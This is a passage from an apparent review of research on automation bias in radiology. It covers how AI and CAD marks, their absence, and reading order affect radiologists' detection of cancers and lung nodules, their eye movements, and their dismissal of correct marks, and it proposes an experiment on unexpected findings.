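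Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for that. Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or they may have found an ambiguous spot and dismissed it because the computer hadn't marked it. The manufacturer designed the software to help readers find suspicious spots, not to judge them. But the version in the study marked most healthy cases, so the absence of marks may have reassured readers more than a mark alarmed them.

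In the earlier trial, readers had more reason to be reassured by a case without marks. In each set of 60 cases, only one or two cancers had no marks, compared with six to 11 healthy cases. In the new set, a third of the unmarked cases were cancers. The readers did not know this, and some never realized it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful this time because fewer of them were distracting.

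Readers were told to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, so this study was closer to second-reader use than the laboratory studies were. But the readers had the marks with them on a printout, so they could have looked at them before finishing their own search.

An earlier paper, *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002), varied the quality of the marks on 120 mammograms with 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcium. The marks covered either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. One radiologist ignored every marked region and reported only what was suspicious elsewhere. The radiologist found 76% of the abnormalities without marks, but only 43% to 60% of the unmarked ones when marks were present. More false marks made detection in the unmarked areas worse.

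The false marks are informative because they gave this radiologist no help. The harm may have come from distraction, or from the effort of tracking which regions to ignore. But the results come from one person working in an unusual way, and when the marks covered 90% of the abnormalities, only about ten were left to find. According to Kunar and colleagues, Zheng's group later reported that marks might reduce detection in unmarked areas, but that study also had few radiologists.

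In Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues' *Clinically missed cancer* (2012), older CAD reduced radiologists' errors, but they ignored more than two-thirds of its marks. Even a radiologist who dismisses most marks can be reassured by an image that has none. Stephen Taplin's team had 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD. He told Patient Care that the technology is hard to ignore and that his results raised the question of whether it could do harm.

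## How does current AI change radiologists' misses and eye movements?

In a 2026 experiment, a typical British breast screening reader caught 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but 39% of the same cancers when using an AI tool that had missed them. The experiment's design probably explains part of that drop, but a better-designed Dutch experiment also suggests that readers miss more cancers when AI fails to mark them. Readers using AI also catch more of the cancers that it marks, which are far more common than the ones it misses. Eye tracking has not yet shown whether readers overlook the unmarked cancers or look at them and dismiss them.

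### Fourteen cancers that the AI missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same mammograms six weeks later with a commercial AI tool from Lunit. The tool scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more.

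The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the tool had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

Median sensitivity for the 14 missed cancers fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from ten cancers to five or six for a typical reader. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a P value of 0.002. If the team used an exact version of its test to compare the ten readers' scores, that is the smallest possible value and means that every reader did worse with the tool.

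For the 14 wrongly marked cases, median specificity rose from 21% without the tool to 39% with it. A typical reader therefore recalled eight or nine of these healthy women for further tests, instead of 11.

The abstract does not report sensitivity for the 26 cancers that the tool marked correctly. Readers' eye movements did not change measurably when the tool was right, according to a passage from the full *Radiology* paper quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026).

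When the tool was wrong, eye movements changed only slightly. On cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI, down from 0.47 without it (P = 0.03). Over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases without any marks, the difference is less than one fixation. On cases the AI wrongly marked, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the abstract and Hall both report them for the wrongly marked cases.

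Taib and colleagues infer that when the tool failed to mark a cancer, readers searched less and so overlooked it. But a fixation rate doesn't show where a reader looked, so one who looked straight at the cancer and dismissed it could have the same rate as one who never looked at it.

### Automation bias or a stricter threshold?

Readers recalled fewer women with cancer and fewer without it, which is the pattern a stricter decision threshold produces. Taib and colleagues consider their results consistent with automation bias, but if readers had simply followed the tool, its wrong marks should have led them to recall more healthy women.

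The readers may have become stricter for reasons unrelated to the marks. All ten read without AI first, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the tool from the effect of reading the same difficult cases a second time. The readers also started out far more willing to recall women than they would be in a clinic. Without AI, they recalled 79% of the healthy women whose mammograms the tool had wrongly marked. In routine English screening, an individual reader recalls about 4% of healthy women, according to data in Gommers's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*.

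That 79% is higher than the 71% of missed cancers that they recalled without AI. The cases that misled the software were evidently hard for people too, and the 71% partly reflects how ready the radiologists were to recall almost anyone in this set. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found a similar pattern in another experiment with far more cancers than usual. Without AI, the radiologists in that experiment had much higher sensitivity and much lower specificity than the original screening readers of the same mammograms. With AI, their sensitivity fell by 7% and their specificity rose by 28%.

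In the British experiment, readers' recall of the wrongly marked healthy women fell from 79% to 61%, and their detection of the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%. Under the standard bell-curve model, a threshold strict enough to explain the first drop would lower detection to about 52%. A generally stricter threshold could therefore explain roughly three fifths of the fall in detection. This estimate assumes that the threshold moved equally for both groups of cases, and it rests on 14 cases in each.

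The scores beside the marks may also explain why there were fewer false alarms. AuntMinnie shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the tool had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. A score of 10 is more reassuring than alarming, so a reader who relied on the tool would have had good reason to dismiss that region. If many of the wrong marks had low scores, automation bias itself could have raised specificity.

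Experience may also affect how readers respond to wrong AI marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries with and without AI marks. When the AI wrongly marked a normal artery, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The British readers were mostly experienced, which may have helped them reject wrong marks.

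Some kinds of wrong advice mislead even experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 82% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Each suggestion rated the whole mammogram, which is harder to ignore than the absence of a circle.

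### A Dutch experiment with the order varied

Gommers and three colleagues at Radboud University Medical Centre avoided the problem of fixed order by varying the order of reading sessions between radiologists. Nine Dutch screening radiologists each read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, once without AI and twice with Transpara. This commercial tool scores regions from 1 to 100, marks those that score 43 or more, and assigns the whole examination a risk category. In one AI session the marks appeared only when the radiologist clicked a button, and in the other they appeared immediately.

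They also included more AI errors than usual. In 48 of the 150 cases, the software had scored a cancer below 43 or a healthy woman's mammogram at 43 or above. Because the AI scored many other cases correctly, they can distinguish a general move to a stricter threshold from reliance on the AI.

| Cases | If readers became stricter throughout | If readers followed the AI | Without AI | Marks on request | Marks at once |
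|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, low score (sensitivity) | Falls | Falls | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Cancer, high score (sensitivity) | Falls | Rises | 79.6% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| No cancer, high score (specificity) | Rises | Falls | 60.1% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| No cancer, low score (specificity) | Rises | Rises | 88.3% | 94.4% | 94.4% |

The results in all four rows changed in the direction expected if readers followed the AI. If readers had instead become stricter about calling an image abnormal across all cases, specificity would have risen for the healthy women the AI wrongly flagged, but it fell slightly.

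The evidence on missed cancers is limited, because the percentages imply that the AI gave only nine cancers a low score. With nine readers, that makes 81 readings. Radiologists caught the cancer in 22 of them without AI, 16 with marks shown on request and 10 with marks shown immediately. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. However, the ROC area for the 48 wrongly scored cases fell significantly, from 0.38 without AI to 0.23 and 0.21 with it.

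An ROC area below 0.5 without AI means that the radiologists usually found the healthy mammograms in this group more suspicious than the cancers. The further drop with AI shows that it influenced them, but not that they trusted it too much. Every cancer in the group had a low AI score and every healthy mammogram had a high one, so giving the scores any weight, even the right amount, would make a radiologist do worse on these cases.

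Overall accuracy is a better test of whether radiologists trusted the AI too much. Across all 150 cases, the ROC area was 0.80 without AI and 0.83 in both AI sessions, not a significant difference. The AI was wrong in a third of the cases, so radiologists who relied on it far too heavily should have become less accurate overall. They did not, because their gains on other cases at least made up for doing worse on the AI's misses.

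In both AI sessions, the risk category appeared as soon as the radiologist opened the case, so radiologists never searched an image before seeing the AI's output. In second-reader use, they would search the image first.

### Looking at less of the breast and finding more cancer

In an earlier study by the same Dutch group, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 12 screening radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms first without AI and then, at least 52 days later, with it. In the AI readings, they saw the AI's risk category immediately and could click to see its marks.

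| Measure | Without AI | With AI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.93 | 0.97 | < .001 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | .06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | .46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | .33 |
| Time looking at the cancer | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | .006 |
| Time until the gaze first reached the cancer | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | .13 |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | .004 |

With AI, the radiologists became more accurate while covering less of the breast. Like the radiologists who searched lung CTs, they already knew where to look. Without AI, they covered only 11% of the breast, but they missed a cancer because they hadn't looked near it in only about 21 of the 900 readings with a cancer present.

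Most misses happened after the radiologist had looked at the cancer. The percentages in Gommers's thesis correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Misses | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked at the cancer | 21 | 10 |
| Looked for up to one second | 50 | 24 |
| Looked for longer than one second | 94 | 81 |
| All misses | 165 | 115 |

An AI mark can help prevent all three kinds of miss. It can draw the radiologist's gaze to a cancer they would have passed over, prompt a longer look at one they would have only glanced at, or give them a reason to recall a woman whose mammogram left them unsure. None of this requires looking over much of the breast, and skipping healthy tissue does no harm. The shares of the three kinds of miss did not change significantly, so the experiment cannot show which kind of help mattered most.

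The same change in gaze could harm a woman whose cancer has no mark, because radiologists now pay less attention to the tissue it lies in. Gommers and colleagues call the new pattern a more efficient search, but they could not test this risk properly because the AI rated none of the 75 cancers low risk. Radiologists caught the four cancers in its intermediate category in 22 of 48 readings without AI and in 19 of 48 with it. One of the women in this category was 50 and had an ill-defined mass in her left breast. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI, and four did with it.

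Radiologists also narrowed their search before they saw any marks. They covered 7.5% of the breast before clicking the button and 4.7% afterwards, compared with 11.1% in the session without AI. They may have searched less because they knew marks were available, which would resemble the "safety net" effect in Du-Crow's work with older CAD. They had also seen the risk category. When it was low, they spent 20 seconds on a mammogram instead of 25, and when it was medium-high, 47 seconds instead of 37. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from RSNA, which publishes Radiology, Jessie Gommers suggests that low scores reassured radiologists and high ones prompted a second look.

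### What the loss would mean in real screening

The 32-point loss in the British experiment applied only to cancers that the AI missed. These made up 35% of the cancers in the test set, so the loss lowered sensitivity for all cancers by about 11 points, before counting any gain on the cancers the AI marked. In a clinic, the AI should miss a much smaller share.

Gommers's figures for Dutch screening help to put this in numbers of patients. Screening there detects about 720 cancers per 100,000 women, and doctors diagnose another 250 or so within two years of a negative result. If readers using AI caught 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers that it missed, the losses would be:

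| Share of cancers that the AI misses | Cancers lost per 100,000 women | Gain in sensitivity on marked cancers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 31 | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 62 | 8.0 points |
| 35% (as in the experiment) | 109 | 17.2 points |

In the 2025 Dutch experiment, AI support raised sensitivity by about 6 points for the cancers that the software rated very high risk. If readers gained that much on every marked cancer and lost 32 points on every unmarked one, AI support would raise overall sensitivity as long as the software missed fewer than about 16% of cancers. In the laboratory search for letters, the limit was higher, at 39%, because correct marks helped more.

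Current software may well do better than 16%. It rated none of the 75 cancers in the Dutch sample low risk, though the true share rated low risk could be up to about 5%. But radiologists had already detected 64 of those cancers at the original screening, so the sample contained fewer difficult cancers than a screening population does. The software can also rate a mammogram high risk because of a different region and leave the cancer unmarked.

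The drop in detection when AI leaves a cancer unmarked could also be larger or smaller in a clinic than in the experiment. It could be larger because readers may trust software more when they rarely see it fail. It could be smaller because readers in a clinic recall far fewer women, so they would miss many of these cancers even without AI, leaving fewer that AI could cause them to miss.

A large trial suggests that AI support helps overall. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, which include any that both the AI and the radiologists missed, numbered 1.55 per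 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the trial compared whole screening programmes, it does not isolate the effect of the AI's marks, and radiologists could still have missed more unmarked cancers despite the overall gain.

### Wider searches and one very trusting reader

A pilot study of chest X-rays by Matsumoto and colleagues found the opposite result for coverage. Three radiologists looked for lung nodules with and without boxes that the researchers had drawn to imitate CAD. On the 96 X-rays with a correctly marked nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer when the boxes were shown. They also took 4.9 seconds longer per image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

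Matsumoto and colleagues attribute the contrast with the Dutch mammography results to differences in image type and task. Session order could also explain it. The Dutch radiologists used AI in their second session, while Matsumoto's used boxes in their first. Both groups looked at less of the images in the second session, perhaps because they knew the images by then or wanted to finish.

The radiologists knew that the boxes were right about 80% of the time, and the researchers had left 24 nodules unmarked. They did not analyse these separately, but the published totals imply how many each radiologist found:

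| | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Radiologist 2 | 16 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Radiologist 3 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Together they found 41 of 72 without boxes and 32 of 72 with them. The entire drop came from Radiologist 2, who went along with the boxes, or their absence, on 95% of the images and found 95 of the 96 marked nodules. This radiologist correctly identified 98% of normal X-rays without a box, up from 65%, but only 17% of normal X-rays with a wrong box, down from 58%. Both sensitivity and specificity followed the boxes, which is much clearer evidence of reliance on the software than the British averages.

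The other two radiologists found slightly more unmarked nodules with boxes than without. If most readers search as well as before, an average can therefore hide a few who rely almost completely on the software. Three readers are too few to show how common such people are.

### Faster reading without better accuracy

The boxes slowed Matsumoto's radiologists, but commercial tools sped up some readers in a larger study. Lemke and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chest Radiography*, tested four commercial tools at the Technical University of Munich. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients once without AI and once with each tool, with 14 days between sessions. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, three of the five read significantly faster with AI, by a median of 6 to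 17 seconds per case, and four were more confident. None of the tools consistently improved accuracy.

Because the study used consecutive patients, the tools made errors about as often as they would in that hospital, so the results are a better guide to everyday use than those from test sets full of AI mistakes. For nodules and for fluid around the lungs, several combinations of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because false alarms increased. The British readers' false alarms decreased instead. The Munich radiologists were less experienced, which fits the aneurysm results, although the two groups also used different software on different images.

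Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the radiologists missed more of the abnormalities that a tool left unmarked, because finding more abnormalities elsewhere could offset those misses.

Some of the additional false alarms may have been real abnormalities. Lemke and colleagues checked the answers against the final clinical reports and, where patients had them, CT scans. If the original radiologist had missed a small nodule, the patient never had a CT, and a study radiologist found the nodule with the tool's help, it would have counted as a false alarm.

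The radiologists may have been faster because the tools made some decisions easier, or because the radiologists spent less time searching for findings the tools hadn't marked. Practice may also have contributed, since each radiologist saw the same X-rays five times.

### What counted as a miss

Both mammography teams scored only breast cancer. Matsumoto and colleagues told their readers to assess only the lung fields, so a broken rib would not have counted. Lemke's team scored five findings: nodules, fluid around the lungs, collapsed lungs, infiltrates (hazy areas, often from infection) and masses in the middle of the chest. EMJ reports no result for any finding outside a tool's target list.

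The new evidence therefore concerns unmarked targets. None of these studies shows whether current AI makes radiologists miss incidental findings or unexpected objects. The narrower coverage in the Dutch experiment is not evidence that radiologists missed other diseases, because nobody recorded whether any were present.

The Munich design could supply the missing evidence if radiologists reported all findings and researchers compared those that one tool marks and another doesn't. For the same reader and X-ray, a mass in the middle of the chest would be a target with the tool that marks it and an incidental finding with the other.

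## Do people miss more when they check an algorithm's output?

People sometimes miss more when they check an algorithm's output. Radiologists missed more cancers on mammograms when they checked an AI system's annotations than when they checked a colleague's, largely because they rejected correct marks. For lung nodules, it seems to matter little whether the algorithm's marks appear during the search or after it. Nobody appears to have tested whether checking an algorithm's output makes people miss something wholly unexpected.

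### How later marks can still cause misses

In second reading, the algorithm's marks appear after the radiologist's first search, so they can't narrow it. But expecting the marks could make that search less careful, as in the "safety net" effect that Du-Crow's team observed.

Many studies could not detect whether readers miss more when they expect an algorithm's marks, because they treat the first pass of second reading, before the marks appear, as the unaided baseline. Suppose a radiologist finds 75 of 100 nodules when no software is available, but only 70 when expecting marks, and the marks then reveal eight more. A study that uses the first pass as its baseline reports a gain of eight nodules, although the software added only three. If the scan also shows something that the software never marks, the marks cannot make up for the less careful search. Researchers therefore need a separate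 session in which readers know that no marks will follow. *Comparison of two reader modes of computer-aided diagnosis in lung nodules* used separate sessions, and points out that three earlier studies took their unaided reading times from the first pass.

Radiologists can also notice a suspicious spot and then dismiss it after seeing the software's output. De Boo's thesis *Advances in digital chest radiography* (2012) includes an experiment led by Bartjan de Hoop, in which two radiologists and four residents looked for lung cancer on 111 chest X-rays. They recorded every suspicious spot, however doubtful, before seeing which areas the software had circled. They then withdrew 117 of their marks, more than a quarter of the total, because the software had not circled those spots.

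| Change after seeing the circles | Cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Marks added | 12 | 54 |
| Marks withdrawn | 11 | 106 |
| Net change | +1 | −52 |

The software led to one additional detection across six readers and 49 tumours. When de Hoop's team recalculated the results as if readers could not withdraw findings, the residents' sensitivity rose from 49% to 55% instead of 51%, but false alarms also rose.

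Marks shown while a radiologist reads an image can affect how they search it. Checking an algorithm's output also changes the task, because the radiologist's main job becomes judging the algorithm's boxes and looking for anything else becomes secondary.

### Second reading compared with concurrent reading

In one experiment, seven people looked for simulated masses that researchers added to normal mammograms. Each person read every image without software, with software as a second reader, and with the software's marks visible from the start. The table shows their sensitivity alongside results from three studies of lung nodules on CT, with average reading times where the researchers reported them.

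| Task | Without software | Second reading | Concurrent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint simulated masses | 42.2% | 54.0% | 59.4% |
| Clearer simulated masses | 75.3% | 78.9% | 79.7% |
| Lung nodules, 2007 | 68% (294 s) | 75% (337 s) | 68% (274 s) |
| Lung nodules, Verona | 74% (135 s) | 86% (330 s) | 80% (195 s) |
| Lung nodules, Wuhan | 44% (235 s) | 67% (294 s) | 65% (165 s) |

Concurrent reading did best for faint masses, probably because seeing the algorithm's marks from the start made readers more confident about the masses they noticed, rather than helping them notice more. Readers gave each suspected mass a probability score, and the table counts only scores of 50 or more. When all the masses they marked are counted, whatever the score, sensitivity is 71.0% in second reading and 70.3% in concurrent reading.

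In a Verona study, *Evaluation of a method of computer-aided detection (CAD) of pulmonary nodules*, Faccioli, D'Onofrio and Pozzi Mucelli (2010) reported that second reading was significantly more sensitive than concurrent reading but took much longer. However, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Lung CAD performs best as second reader*, two qualified radiologists did the second reading and two residents did the concurrent reading. The radiologists had also read the same scans without software at least two months earlier. The residents never read them unaided, so nobody knows how much the software's marks helped them.

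Session order could explain some of the other differences. In the 2007 study, four radiologists read 50 scans with concurrent marks first and did the second-reader session a median of 14 weeks later. The Wuhan readers, who used deep-learning software, also did their second-reader session last, after they had already seen the scans twice.

The difference between concurrent and second reading disappeared when a team at Kobe University varied the order of its sessions. Four radiologists read low-dose scans from 48 patients both ways, and their average accuracy was 0.72 with concurrent marks and 0.71 in second reading, on a scale where 1 is perfect (AuntMinnie, 2010, *Concurrent lung CAD equivalent to second read*). Two did better with each method. The same lead researcher found no significant difference in a later experiment with six radiologists, although concurrent reading took 132 seconds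 per scan, against 210 for second reading (Matsumoto, Ohno and colleagues, 2013, *Computer-aided detection of lung nodules on multidetector CT*).

Readers may find the same number of nodules with and without software but miss different ones. In the 2007 study, the software helped the radiologists find more nodules in second reading, so it must have marked some that they had overlooked. Yet with concurrent marks they found no more nodules above 4 mm than without software. They may have rejected more of the correct marks, or they may have found more of the marked nodules but missed a similar number of unmarked ones. The shorter reading time fits the second explanation, but the study did not count marked and unmarked nodules separately, and neither do the Kobe and Verona reports. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* adds that comparisons of reading order often involve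 only one task, so they provide no evidence about other kinds of abnormalities.

### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at how reading order affects individual decisions. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to decide which of 33 findings were present on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI system gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

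Findings that score just above and just below 60% have almost the same evidence behind them, so any sharp difference in how often radiologists reported them is probably due to the triangle.

| AI confidence in the finding | Reported when the output was visible from the start | Reported when radiologists answered first |
|---|---|---|
| 60–65%, with a triangle | 48% | 40% |
| 55–59%, no triangle | 20% | 25% |

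The triangle had more influence on radiologists who saw it from the start than on those who answered before seeing it. The first group reported fewer of the findings that fell just short of getting a triangle, as expected if a missing mark reassures people, but the 5-point gap is within the margin of error. Across all findings, the two groups missed nearly the same share, 16% and 17% respectively. The triangles also made little difference to how the two groups judged findings that needed urgent care.

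Answering first protected radiologists from the AI's mistakes, but it also meant they lost most of the benefit of its help. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than either group. De Hoop's readers were much more willing to withdraw their marks. This may be because the veterinary radiologists had committed to a definite yes or no, while de Hoop's readers had been asked to note even very doubtful spots. The marks they withdrew had an average confidence of 1.6 out of 4.

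The radiologists could see a list of all 33 findings, so this experiment is more like the one in which nearly every radiologist noticed the breast mass than the one in which most missed it.

### When AI gives the first opinion

Marks from a person can also change how radiologists read. In a British lung screening study, radiologists read CT scans that radiographers, the staff who operate the scanners, had already marked. Most of the radiologists found more nodules and read faster, but they also raised more false alarms, according to *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers*. Researchers therefore have to compare checking an algorithm with checking a person to learn which effects are specific to algorithms.

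*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 French study, had four radiologists check annotated mammograms. For each mammogram, it randomized whether the annotations came from an AI system or from one of five other radiologists, and whether the checking radiologist was told which. The annotation boxes looked the same either way.

The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI gave the first opinion as when a human did, after adjusting for whether that opinion was right. The team concluded that radiologists corrected the AI's errors more readily than a colleague's. Yet final accuracy was lower with the AI first (80.8%) than with a human first (85.0%).

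Both results can hold because the AI made many more errors. On its own it was right 74.0% of the time, and the human first readers were right 84.5% of the time. Suppose that the checking radiologists correct 20% of a colleague's errors. Twice the odds means that they correct 33% of the AI's. If they introduce no new errors, the arithmetic for 1,000 decisions is:

| | Human first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
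| Wrong first opinions | 155 | 260 |
| Corrected | 31 | 87 |
| Still wrong | 124 | 173 |

People checking the AI's output would have to correct 52% of its errors to finish with as few errors as in the human-first column, so their odds of correcting an error would have to be more than four times as high.

The team attributes the higher correction rate to greater scrutiny of the AI, which probably explains some of it. Radiologists corrected errors in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the annotations, compared with 13.6% when they didn't. But the AI's errors may also have been easier to recognize. Its false alarms included 33 coarse calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, and 23 patches of normal tissue, whereas a spot that fooled one radiologist is more likely to fool another. The statistical model accounts for whether the first opinion was wrong, but not for how obvious the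 error was.

Most of the corrected errors were false alarms, so the doubled odds are weak evidence about missed cancers. Final sensitivity was 85.2% with AI first and 90.7% with a human first. With about 184 readings of a cancer in each group, that is roughly 27 misses after AI and 17 after a human. In 13 of the misses after AI, the system had correctly marked the cancer and the radiologist dismissed it, which never happened after a human first reading. Without those 13, the two groups would have missed about the same number, so there is no sign here that radiologists were worse at finding cancers the AI had left unmarked. The numbers are small, and the whole difference in sensitivity could be due to chance.

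The four radiologists always had annotations from the AI or a colleague, so the experiment can't show directly whether checking an algorithm is worse than reading alone. The human first readers, who did read alone, had an average sensitivity of 84.3%. Checking the AI gave about the same sensitivity, though this comparison is rough because the readers were different people. Checking a colleague gave higher sensitivity than checking the AI.

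### Rejecting correct marks

Dismissed marks are a much larger problem in some other studies. Nishikawa and colleagues found that radiologists reading mammograms ignored 71% of correct marks. Nishikawa had reported a similar figure, 70%, at a 2006 meeting. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, the radiologists had wrongly judged the cancers to be benign. On 59 occasions in de Hoop's chest X-ray experiment, the software correctly circled a cancer that a reader had missed, and the readers rejected 47 of those circles (80%).

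Rejection rates depend heavily on which marks researchers count. In *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* (De Boo, van Hoorn and colleagues, 2012), six readers dismissed only 17% of correct marks, but that figure includes marks on nodules they had already found, whereas the 80% figure covers only cancers that readers had missed. In another chest X-ray study, readers rejected 70 of 127 correct marks (55%) on nodules they had missed, but the software still made them more accurate overall.

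De Hoop's readers had good reason to be sceptical of the software, which placed an average of 2.4 false circles on each X-ray, or about 1,600 across all six readers. Of the circles that could have changed a reader's mind, only about one in 28 was on a missed cancer. The readers accepted 20% of the correct circles and around 3% of the false ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent. They were also usually right to withdraw a doubtful mark that the software had not confirmed, since 106 of the 117 marks they withdrew were false alarms. These decisions were sensible on average, but together they cancelled almost all of the software's benefit.

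Practice doesn't easily stop readers from dismissing correct marks. De Boo and colleagues divided 140 chest X-rays into four sets and reviewed every case with the reader after each set, including which marks had been correct. Readers dismissed 16 correct marks in the first two sets and 16 in the last two. More than three quarters of the dismissed marks were on faint or very faint nodules. A circle shows readers where to look, but they still have to decide whether the faint shadow inside it is a nodule or a crossing of ribs and vessels.

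These misses are the reverse of automation bias, because the software pointed to the abnormality and the reader overruled it. They also make a reader's final sensitivity a poor measure of how well they searched. In the experiment with faint simulated masses, the software marked 73.5% of them, but readers with concurrent marks confidently reported only 59.4%. At least 14% of all the masses therefore had a correct mark that the readers did not act on.

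### Do people who check AI output miss unexpected objects?

No published experiment appears to have shown radiologists an unexpected object while they were reading with an AI aid or checking its output. Hults and colleagues found only five papers on inattentional blindness in radiology at all. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) tests whether AI models leave out important things outside their assigned task, so it is relevant to what gets marked but not to what a person notices.

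A laboratory study, *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026), offers some indirect evidence that checking takes attention. The researchers taught 51 students to sort coloured shapes into two types, then showed them pairs of shapes with labels that supposedly came from an AI. They estimated attentional capacity, roughly how fast a person takes in what is on the screen, by asking the students which of two events came first. Capacity was lower when both labels were wrong than when both were right, and this drop did not appear to help the students judge the labels. A radiologist working through several false marks might also have less attention left for an unexpected finding such as a lost guidewire. But the students were not looking at medical images, and nothing unexpected appeared.

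Software that finds the nodules could equally free radiologists to look more carefully at the rest of the scan. But Drew told Imaging Technology News (2020) that AI would not necessarily solve the problem of missed findings, because an algorithm is only as good as its training and programming.

An experiment could settle this by running the guidewire test, in which the wire appears only on the last scan, with and without software. All groups would read the same scans, and the software would place the same marks for every group that saw them, none of them near the wire. Chance would assign each radiologist to one group:

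| Group | Task on the last scan | When the researchers ask about the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Search with no software | After the search |
| Expecting marks | Search, knowing that marks will follow | Before the marks appear |
| Second reading | Search, then go through the marks | After the marks |
| Concurrent reading | Search with the marks on | After the search |
| Checking | Confirm, dismiss or add to the marks | After checking |

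If the group expecting marks missed the wire more often than the unaided group, the promise of help would be the cause, since neither group had seen a mark on that scan. If the concurrent-reading group missed it more often than the unaided group, that would suggest the marks themselves were the cause. If the checking group missed it even more often, the likely cause would be the instruction to judge marks instead of searching. Second reading also gives people another look at the scan, so a sixth group should look twice without software.

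Some radiologists in every group should see the last scan without the wire, and everyone else should take the full-attention check at the end. Eye tracking would show whether the algorithm's marks had narrowed the radiologists' search. It could use measures such as coverage and dwell time, as Matsumoto and colleagues did in their 2026 chest X-ray study.

The researchers should choose a wire that about half of unaided radiologists notice. If 83% miss it without software, as happened with the gorilla, the miss rate has little room to rise. With a baseline of 50%, detecting a rise of 14 percentage points would take about 190 radiologists per group, or more than 1,100 for all six, not counting those shown no wire. A team that could recruit only 400 would do better to compare unaided reading with checking the software's output and leave the other groups for later.

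## Do computer overlays hide unexpected objects in other visual tasks?

Computer overlays can make people miss unexpected objects, though not in every experiment. In the clearest case, 12 of 17 surgeons and trainees with an ordinary camera view noticed at least one of two unexpected objects, but only 1 of 15 did when a computer drew hidden anatomy over the view. The largest surgical experiment found no clear effect of the overlay, but how busy the surgeons were had a large effect. Participants in these studies had computer assistance and were not told to look for the unexpected objects. Researchers have not yet tested this combination with marks on medical images.

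### How a surgical overlay works

A surgeon who operates through an endoscope, a thin camera, sees only surfaces, so an artery a few millimetres behind a sinus wall is invisible. An overlay draws such structures on the live picture where they should be.

To make a surgical overlay, someone outlines the structure on each slice of a CT or MRI scan, and software joins the outlines into a three-dimensional model. The system then aligns the model with the patient and keeps it aligned as the view moves. In a soft organ such as the kidney, it must also allow for changes in shape. Each step can introduce errors. Hughes-Hallett (2015), in *The Image-Enhanced Operating Environment in Robot Assisted Laparoscopic Partial Nephrectomy*, had nine people, most of them surgeons, outline ten kidney tumours. At its worst point, the average outline was about 3 mm from the boundary that best fitted all nine.

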